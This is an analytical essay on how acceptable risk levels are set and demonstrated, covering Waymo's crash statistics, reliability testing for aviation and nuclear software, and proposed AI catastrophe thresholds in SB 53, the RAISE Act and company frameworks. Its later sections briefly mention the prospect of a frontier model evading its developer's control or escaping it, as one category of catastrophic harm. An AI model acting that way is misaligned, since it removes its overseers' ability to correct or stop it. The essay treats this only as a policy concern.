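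They also object to offsetting a negligent act against lives saved elsewhere. A driver who runs a red light and kills somebody cannot use a perfect record over the previous 40 years as a defense, and they would hold the manufacturer of an automated car to the same standard. They want manufacturers to count all crashes, including those that were legally another driver's fault, because a robotaxi that brakes for no visible reason might get hit from behind twice as often as other cars without ever being legally at fault.

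Later events have supported some of these concerns. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin. Nobody was hurt, and the company's average record was excellent, but the recall was justified because the cars were breaking a rule that protects children. Koopman and Widen had also warned that a power outage could affect hundreds of automated cars at once. In the same month as the recall, a blackout in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stuck at dark traffic lights, and the company suspended its service.

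Cruise, once Waymo's main rival, lost its business after a single crash. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended the company's permits, partly because officials believed it had withheld information about the crash. General Motors later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

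The rule against shifting risk is hard to apply strictly. If a regulator checks 20 groups of road users, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one group will appear worse off even if none is. Strictly applied, the rule could also block a vehicle that saves many lives because it slightly increases harm to one group. Requiring a repair in response to such a pattern, as with the school buses, would be more reasonable than automatically refusing approval.

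### The cost of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for a low threshold in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They simulated hundreds of futures and compared allowing automated cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

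Most of the lives saved by introducing automated cars early are saved later, after the cars improve. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If automated cars did a fifth of the driving and were 10 percent safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 800 deaths a year. If they were 90 percent safer, they would prevent 7,200. Introducing them early enough to reach that level three years sooner would prevent roughly 20,000 deaths.

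The argument depends on whether cars have to be in public use to improve. If developers can learn as much from simulation and supervised testing, fewer lives are lost by waiting. The argument depends just as much on the public's reaction. If a backlash after an early crash delayed the safer cars by three years, the same 20,000 lives would be lost. Koopman and Widen consider such a backlash likely and cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but that wide acceptance could require a hundredfold improvement.

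A 10 percent threshold is also impractical early in deployment. When Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies had driven perhaps one to three million miles each, while American drivers average 74 million miles per death. Nobody could have known whether the cars were 10 percent safer or 10 percent more dangerous. Kalra and Groves are probably right that waiting for near perfection would lead to avoidable deaths, but their rule requires knowledge that regulators lack when they have to decide.

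Junietz and colleagues also expect delaying the vehicles to result in more deaths. As a compromise, they describe limiting the number of vehicles while their safety is uncertain, monitoring every accident and near miss, and updating the software when a problem appears. The EU's cap of 1,500 registrations similarly permits learning on real roads while keeping the harm small if the vehicles prove more dangerous than expected.

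### Waymo's record

Waymo says its latest crash figures cover more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

Waymo gives the percentage reductions and the numbers of crashes avoided, from which the approximate counts below follow. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts:

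| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78–86% |
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79–84% |

These intervals cover only the luck in Waymo's own crash counts. They treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

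The human benchmark needs several corrections. People often do not report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues, covering 7.1 million miles, adjusted the human rate for underreporting, vehicle type and road type. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes for Waymo. The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed since then, although Waymo has driven almost 40 times as far and expanded to more cities. The early result is therefore unlikely to have come from luck or unusually easy streets.

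Waymo's advantage in serious crashes would also hold against a much stricter yardstick. If the right human rate were only a fifth of the one Waymo uses, a change as large as the gap between Pennsylvania's safest and most dangerous roads, human drivers would still have had about 12 serious crashes, compared with Waymo's 3. For all injury crashes, the same change would lower the human figure to 205, compared with Waymo's 185, and nearly eliminate the advantage. Koopman and Widen noted that a very large safety margin would make the details of the comparison less important, and Waymo appears to have reached one for serious crashes.

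Waymo produced these comparisons itself, but outsiders can check its crash reports, and the study of insurance claims found similar reductions. The results apply to the places where Waymo operates, and analysts caution that its cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In an earlier version of the company's data page, the human benchmark covered only surface streets, which exclude freeways. The record therefore provides little evidence about safety on rural highways or in snow.

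It also cannot yet show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers in 2022. At that rate, about 3.6 deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven, though the rate on city streets may be different. At least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car by the end of 2025, and in both cases another road user started the crash. If the total through June 2026 were still two, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from a fifteenth of the national rate to double it.

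The EU's example criterion gives an equally uncertain result. At an average of 25 km/h, Waymo's cars have operated for about 17 million hours, and the criterion would allow 1.7 deaths in that time. Two deaths are compatible with a rate well below that limit or several times above it. The large drop in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, unless the cars have a rare and unusually deadly kind of failure.

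## Showing that a new system meets a borrowed number

Even Waymo's record is too short to establish its death rate, and regulators who borrow a very low limit usually have to judge a new system on far less data.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour, whatever happened in earlier hours. Its chance of running n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To find the highest rate that remains plausible after n failure-free hours, statisticians look for the p that would have made such a good result only 5 percent likely:

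e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n after n hours, miles or patients without an event.

A manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death to show that a driverless shuttle meets the EU's example criterion of one death in ten million hours. Showing that it meets the aircraft limit of one in a billion hours for each catastrophic failure condition would take 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take 10 years to reach 30 million hours and 1,000 years to reach 3 billion. The world's large jets, at 2025 traffic levels and two hours a flight, would need more than 40 years to fly 3 billion hours.

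These totals are minimums. A system that only just meets the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing such a test without an event. A system twice as safe as the limit has a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74 percent chance.

A regulator can allow for bad luck by permitting one event, but it must then raise the multiplier from 3 to 4.7 and say so before the test starts. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn against extending a test after a failure, because every extension gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck. Restarting the test has the same effect. If a developer could run it 14 times, a system exactly at the limit would have an even chance of passing at least once.

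*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to automated cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2016. Driving that far without a death is compatible with a death rate 200 times that of human drivers.

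Estimating the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe 96 deaths to get within 20 percent of the true figure. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, challenges the assumption of such a small fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet that large on public roads would be a product in use rather than a test before approval, and no developer would leave the software unchanged for 14 years.

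Waymo has now driven almost exactly RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and there has been at least one. With two deaths, the multiplier is 6.3, and the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles rises to about 580 million miles.

More frequent harms are much easier to test for. Police report about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million injury-free miles would be enough. Testers can also accept less confidence. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an example in ISO 21448, an international standard for driver-assistance and automated driving systems, uses 67 percent, which cuts the multiplier from 3 to 1.1. That makes the test much shorter, but a system exactly at the limit would pass one time in three.

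### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

Two papers published in 1993 argued that nobody could demonstrate the failure rates required of critical aircraft software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

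Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers fixed the faults they found. Its chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six rounds of repairs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the returns diminish. Testers find the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to be confident that it hasn't is another long run without failures.

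Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no other information, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore have to watch the program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it even odds of running a billion more.

Evidence about how a company develops software gives only limited support to a claim that a new program meets its target. Suppose that a development method has produced ten programs and all ten met their targets. If the observer began with no opinion of the method, the chance that the eleventh program also succeeds is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is large when the target is one in a billion. Even that calculation assumes that the eleventh project resembles the other ten, and Littlewood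 and Strigini knew of no way to measure how closely, for example, building software for automatic landing resembles building software for flight controls.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that has to act only once a day and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second. Engineers could show in 1.3 years that such a system meets a comparable target. The method could suit some emergency shutdown systems but not flight controls, which handle at least ten inputs a second.

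Aviation regulators require strict development and checking of software instead of a numerical failure rate, and the calculated one-in-a-billion rate leaves software faults out. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash on record was due to a failure of software developed under the main aviation standard. This is good evidence for the method, though it took decades of flying to collect. It also doesn't cover crashes caused by software that worked as specified, as on the 737 MAX.

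British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s instead barred analysts from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to add a separate system. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) found that requirements had since become stricter without matching progress in testing. The required failure probability per demand was one in ten million for the protection system at Sizewell B and one in a billion for the one at a proposed new British reactor.

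### Splitting a system into independent parts

Aircraft engineers multiply the failure rates of a part and its backup to estimate how often both will fail, and the same method can shorten the testing of a new system. Suppose an automated car detects pedestrians with a camera and a laser scanner, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. Confirming each sensor's rate takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, whereas confirming the pair's rate directly would take about 300 million.

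The reduction in testing comes entirely from assuming that the two sensors fail independently. If the scanner misses 1 percent of the pedestrians that the camera misses, perhaps because both struggle in heavy rain, the joint miss rate is one in a million, a hundred times the calculated rate. The expected number of joint misses in 30,000 encounters is then 0.03, so the testers would almost certainly see none and might conclude that the sensors were independent.

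Butler and Finelli made this argument about programs written by separate teams to do the same job. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already tested the idea by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that applies even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

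Engineers can also split a failure into steps that happen one after another. Betschinske and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that brakes needlessly only if it first predicts a collision that isn't coming and then acts on that prediction. False predictions are more frequent than false braking, so testers can measure them sooner. The steps must also share the confidence requirement, so testers who establish each step's probability with 97.5 percent confidence have 95 percent confidence in the product of the two probabilities. The method becomes unreliable when testers take the second step's probability from an older model, since the new one may respond differently to false predictions.

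### Simulation weighted by how often situations occur

Ciuffo and colleagues list simulation among the ways in which manufacturers can show that they meet the EU's rules for driverless vehicles. The manufacturer simulates each kind of situation many times, estimates how often it ends in a death and multiplies by how often the situation occurs on real roads. In an invented example:

| Situation | How often it occurs | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per hour |
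|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in closely | Once in 10 hours | 1 in 10 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian steps into the road | Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 50,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| An object lies on the road at night | Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the limit of one in ten million. But if the list leaves out a situation that occurs once in a million hours and kills somebody half the time, that situation alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁷, five times the limit. If the manufacturer built its list from a million hours of recorded driving, there is a 37 percent chance that the recordings contain no example of it.

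Ciuffo and colleagues accept that the results depend on a sufficiently complete list of situations and on accurate models of the vehicle's weaknesses. Manufacturers can also replay entire recorded trips with new software. This avoids choosing the situations by hand, but it leaves out any that the original cars never encountered.

In 1993 the length of a feasible test was the main limit on what statistical testing could show. By 2011 Littlewood and Strigini thought that fast, cheap computers had eased that problem, but that testers now had to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each simulated outcome was correct. A billion simulated hours cannot establish a rate of one in a billion if there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out something important.

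### Counting near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they supply data sooner. Statisticians measure how close each encounter came to a collision, for example by the time left before impact. They then fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to zero to estimate how often collisions would occur. According to Betschinske and colleagues, researchers who did this with recordings of ordinary driving needed much less driving than a conventional test would to get collision rates consistent with accident statistics. But the estimates varied greatly with the measure of closeness, and nobody has established which measure to use.

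The curve also describes only crashes that develop out of near misses. A car that keeps generous distances but occasionally fails to detect a cyclist would have an excellent near-miss record until its first fatal crash. Near misses are more reliable as warnings than as a way to calculate a rate. The Lion Air plane in the first 737 MAX crash had the same fault on its previous flight, which landed safely, and that one event was reason enough to investigate.

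### Staged release

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem for developers, in which the uncertainty about a car's safety is too great to justify large-scale use, but only large-scale use can resolve it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise warns that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

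The usual solution is to start with a small deployment and expand it while the safety record stays good. Waymo grew this way, and by early 2026 its service was open to the public in ten American cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026). Safety researchers call this practice "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that the practice is inevitable, because any safety claim made before release has a real chance of being wrong. Their method uses the record so far to calculate a minimum chance that the next period will pass without a failure, and the developer expands only as far as that minimum allows.

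Staging limits the harm from a failure but doesn't make a good record any more likely. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with one million failure-free hours and no other evidence of safety has a 1 in 30 chance of reaching 30 million without a failure, however many stages the developer uses. Suppose the true rate is one death in a million hours, ten times the limit, and investigators need three months to understand the first death. In that time, a fleet that runs 30 million hours a year would cause an expected 7.5 more deaths, compared with 0.25 for a fleet that runs one million.

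The method therefore works best when failures are visible, happen one at a time and leave the developer able to stop. It offers little protection if the first failure could be a disaster, or if the harm takes years to appear, as with the heart valves that wore out early.

Changes to the system also weaken the evidence, because a developer who updates the software every few weeks never has a long record for the current version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examines how far an old version's record can count toward a new one. In one case, the old version had driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessors were 80 percent confident that the new one was at least as safe. The new version still needed a great deal of testing before they could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that it was 100 times safer than human drivers. The old record counted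 for much less because there was a 20 percent chance that the update had made the system less safe.

### Borrowing earlier data

An analyst can use Bayesian statistics to combine an old record with a new one. The analyst first expresses what is known beforehand as k events in h hours. Under Littlewood and Strigini's updating rule, x more events in t more hours change the record to k + x events in h + t hours. Dividing events by hours then gives the posterior mean, which is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how probable each one is after the update.

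Suppose earlier systems had 5 events in 50 million hours and the limit is 1 event in 10 million hours. The new system is similar but not identical, so the analyst counts the old record at a tenth of its weight, as 0.5 events in 5 million hours. The new system then runs for 1 million hours without an event. The combined record is 0.5 events in 6 million hours.

| Evidence | Posterior mean, per hour | 95% upper bound, per hour |
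|---|---|---|
| New system alone, by the rule of three | – | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| New system plus a tenth of the old record | 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Limit | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The mean is below the limit, but the upper bound is more than three times the limit. The probability that the true rate is below the limit is about 73 percent. On the new data alone, the rate could be 30 times the limit. The developer would need about 14 million failure-free hours to bring the combined bound below the limit, roughly half of the 30 million needed without borrowing.

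Nobody measured the one-tenth weight, and lowering it can make the new system look safer only because the analyst trusts the old evidence less. At a weight of one hundredth, the mean falls to 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ and the upper bound to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. This happens because discounting the old record removes its failures along with its hours, so the calculation starts from a prior concentrated near zero.

Adding a standard starting assumption removes this effect. Betschinske and colleagues discuss two, which amount to adding half an event or one whole event before any data come in. The mean in the example rises to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with half an event and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ with a whole event, both above the limit. The apparent pass therefore depended on a choice that a reader could easily overlook. Until engineers agree on how to turn earlier experience into a starting assumption, Betschinske and colleagues recommend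 adding the whole event, which reproduces the rule of three when there is no old record.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst states only one or two initial beliefs and assumes the worst about everything else. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes its use for automated cars, including claims that software has no dangerous faults. Suppose assessors are 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous fault. The worst case is that, if it does have one, its failure rate is just above the limit, where a violation is hardest to detect. The assessors would then need 7.5 million failure-free hours to be 95 percent confident of meeting a limit of one failure in ten million hours. If they began only 50 percent sure, they would need 29 million, almost as many as under the rule of three. If they began 95 percent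 sure, they would need none. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but the result still depends mostly on the initial belief, a dependence that Littlewood and Strigini objected to in 1993.

### Using one record twice

The old record in the example has a rate of 5 in 50 million, which equals the limit of one in ten million. A regulator that required the new system to be at least as good as the old ones would have set the limit from that record. The analyst then used the same record as evidence that the new system complied.

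Using the old systems' record both to set the limit and to estimate the new system's failure rate is circular. Before the new system has run, the borrowed record puts the mean estimate at the limit, whatever weight the analyst gives it, so a single failure-free hour would bring the estimate below the limit. If the old systems had been ten times as dangerous, with 50 events, the limit would have been ten times higher, and one failure-free hour would still have been enough to pass. The old record sets how safe the new system has to be, but it is evidence that the new system is that safe only if there are separate reasons to think the two behave alike.

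A regulator can avoid most of the problem by taking the limit and the supporting evidence from different sources. For an automated car, the limit could come from human drivers and the borrowed evidence from the company's previous software. An adjustment factor below 1 also helps. If the new system had to be three times as safe as the old ones, the limit would be 3.3 × 10⁻⁸, and the mean of 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ would fail. The regulator should also compare the upper bound, not the mean, with the limit, fix the weight before the trial begins, and ask for the result without the borrowed evidence.

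### Certificates for neural networks

Levy and Perl propose an aviation-style certificate for AI systems. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and defines the range of conditions in which the system must work. A tester, who needs no access to the system's internals, alters inputs at random within that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable probability, and it must be tested again after any material update.

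One example applies aviation's failure limit of one in a billion per operating hour to a camera system that detects pedestrians and triggers emergency braking. The limit is divided among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs.

For each altered image, the method records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to those scores and estimates the chance of a failure from the curve's tail, so the tester doesn't have to wait for a billion-to-one failure. This is extrapolation, much like the near-miss method, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores do not follow the curve. When testers put typing errors into text for language models, the scores often did not follow it. The estimates were still close, at 94.44 percent against a true figure of 94.61 percent in one case, but that error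 of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

The last step, going from a sample of images to all images, has a similar problem. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far a sample average can stray from the true one. Levy and Perl say that developers can use it to calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give the result for their example, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need more than 70 years. Levy and Perl also compare a failure rate per altered image with a limit per hour, although a camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

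Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not certified a real one. For a limit such as one failure in a thousand, the same formula requires about 2.3 million images, which is practical. The first half of the proposal, in which an authority fixes the number and the conditions in advance, is useful however strict the limit is.

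## Where proposed AI risk numbers come from

Levy and Perl borrowed aviation's limit for a camera system with a single function. People compare frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, with the same few industries, even though these models have many uses and no obvious predecessor. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison makes a one-in-ten risk look absurdly high but doesn't establish how low an acceptable risk would be.

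### Russell's limit on the chance of extinction

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025) reports an argument by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell argued that if one in ten million a year is an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In the formula T = b × a / n, b is 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a is between a tenth and a hundredth.

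One in ten million is far stricter than the usual nuclear goals. American regulators generally aim for less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and an international advisory group recommended one in 100,000 for new plants in 1999. The British nuclear limits that Koessler and colleagues cite are for individual risk, not for meltdowns. Figures near Russell's do appear in designers' own calculations for recent reactors:

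| Source of the meltdown figure | Meltdowns per reactor-year | Extinction limit by Russell's reasoning, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual American goal | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| International goal for new plants | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Calculated for the Westinghouse AP1000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Russell's premise | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Calculated for the ESBWR, a design nobody has built | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

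A designer's calculation is a weak basis for a claim about acceptable risk. It gives the rate that engineers think they have achieved, which may be much lower than the rate a regulator would tolerate, and the world's reactors have had more meltdowns than analysts predicted. Russell's premise also varies. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell put the accepted meltdown risk at one in a million, ten times his other figure, but kept the limit for extinction at one in 100 million. The limit probably doesn't depend much on the premise, since the premise can change tenfold without changing the limit.

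Russell's step from a meltdown to extinction is even harder to defend. A United Nations-backed study estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed to its radiation. Extinction would kill about two million times as many. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 20 trillion a year, not 1 in 100 million. The two figures also use different units. Russell's meltdown figure makes sense only as a rate per reactor, which for 400 reactors means one meltdown every 25,000 years on average, whereas his extinction limit has to cover all AI systems together.

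Societal risk is a better measure here than individual risk because extinction would kill everyone at once. The limit looks strict when judged by individual risk, though. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100 million gives each person the same yearly chance of dying from it, which is a hundredth of the level at which HSE usually stops pressing for reductions.

Russell gave a different reason for the same number in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk "from asteroids and so on". This reason supports the number better, since the philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet is about one in a million per century, or 1 in 100 million a year.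 But Ord's estimate for supervolcanoes was a hundred times higher, so the limit depends on what "and so on" includes.

A limit equal to the background risk would also allow AI to double the total risk. Regulators who start from a background rate usually allow only a fraction of it. Allowing one twentieth, as the railway rule does, would lower the limit to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and allowing one thousandth, as the American nuclear goals do, would lower it to 1 × 10⁻¹¹.

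Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Given his limits, that implies a present risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year. Whitworth lists estimates of 10 percent from Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, and 25 percent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity. Neither estimate has a stated period. A 10 percent chance is about 1 in 1,000 a year if spread over a century, but about 1 in 100 a year if spread over a decade, which would make Russell's multiple ten times larger.

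The estimates are guesses, and Russell testified that he could not say where the widely quoted ones come from. But if they are even roughly right, his conclusion holds for any nuclear figure in the table, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year is a hundred times the loosest nuclear limit.

The number is much less useful for approving a system. Koch reports that Russell wants developers to demonstrate, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined threshold. By the rule of three, it would take 300 million years without an extinction to show from the record alone that the rate is below 1 in 100 million a year. A developer would therefore have to rely entirely on arguments about how the system works, and Russell says nobody understands current systems well enough to make those arguments.

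### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California lawmakers have chosen a number for severity instead. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

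This definition contains no probability. An incident that kills 60 people causes six expected deaths a year if its yearly chance is one in ten, but only one death every 17,000 years on average if the chance is one in a million. Companies and courts have to decide whether either risk is "material". HSE's 2001 proposal for major industrial sites used almost the same severity, 50 or more deaths, but also specified a frequency.

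A severity threshold is enough for some of what SB 53 does. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but it sets no limit on risk itself. Officials can also count casualties after an incident without estimating how likely it was. However, a company can't use a severity threshold alone to decide when a model is safe enough to release.

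The origin of the 50-casualty threshold is unclear. In July 2025 the bill's threshold was more than 100 people, according to *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By the committee's September analysis, the figure was 50. That analysis lists 13 ways legislators had narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. The list does not include the lower threshold, which broadened the bill.

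SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage imply that harm to one person counts for as much as $20 million of damage. A threshold of 100 people would have implied $10 million. The US Department of Transportation valued a prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024, which is between the two. This may be a coincidence, and the comparison is loose because SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people qualifies even if nobody dies.

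The July text covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September text covers only harm from a single incident. This change may matter more than the number. Twenty linked cyberattacks that each caused $100 million in damage could have qualified as a scheme in July. Under the final wording, they would qualify only if a court treated them as one incident. A model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate incidents would not meet the threshold.

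New York's legislature also used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion in its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. Later amendments negotiated with the governor brought the act close to California's law.

OpenAI then used the number in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53. The framework covers risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. That example omits serious injuries, although the framework's broader definition of severe harm could include them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lower threshold therefore seems to come from the law, not from any analysis by OpenAI of how much harm would be unacceptable.

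### Using the line to block a model

Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in Congress in October 2026. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

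TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the idea that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would be no problem. This is a weak objection because every threshold has cases just below it. A bigger problem is that the proposal sets no probability, so a judge would have to decide how likely the harm must be before the government could stop a product that might be worth billions of dollars.

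"Imminent" describes when harm might happen, not how likely it is, so it does not fill the gap. Suppose one model has a 10 percent chance of helping terrorists kill 1,000 people within five years, and another has a 1 percent chance of causing 60 deaths next week. The expected harm from the first is more than 100 times greater, but the second fits "imminent" better.

The bill would also make the gap hard to close later. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but critics noted that the draft doesn't require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies". After the criticism,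 the company promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, and its head of federal affairs suggested that later proposals would address some other issues.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want AI developers and regulators to state a probability of harm as well as a severity. In their example, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y blank because choosing them means weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the values.

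Since estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, they recommend using the risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds:

1. A company or regulator states how much risk it will accept.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the steps by which an AI system could lead to the harm.
3. They use the model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.
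4. Testers check whether a new system has reached that level of ability. If it has, the company must have the safeguards in place before going ahead.

An invented example shows why the third step is hard. Suppose a company decides that its AI system may add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. Its analysts believe that 20 groups a year try to make such a weapon and fail for lack of skill. The system may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, confirming an increase that small would take 600,000 attempts without a success, even if volunteers attempted a harmless substitute task, so the analysts would have to judge which test score corresponds to that much help.

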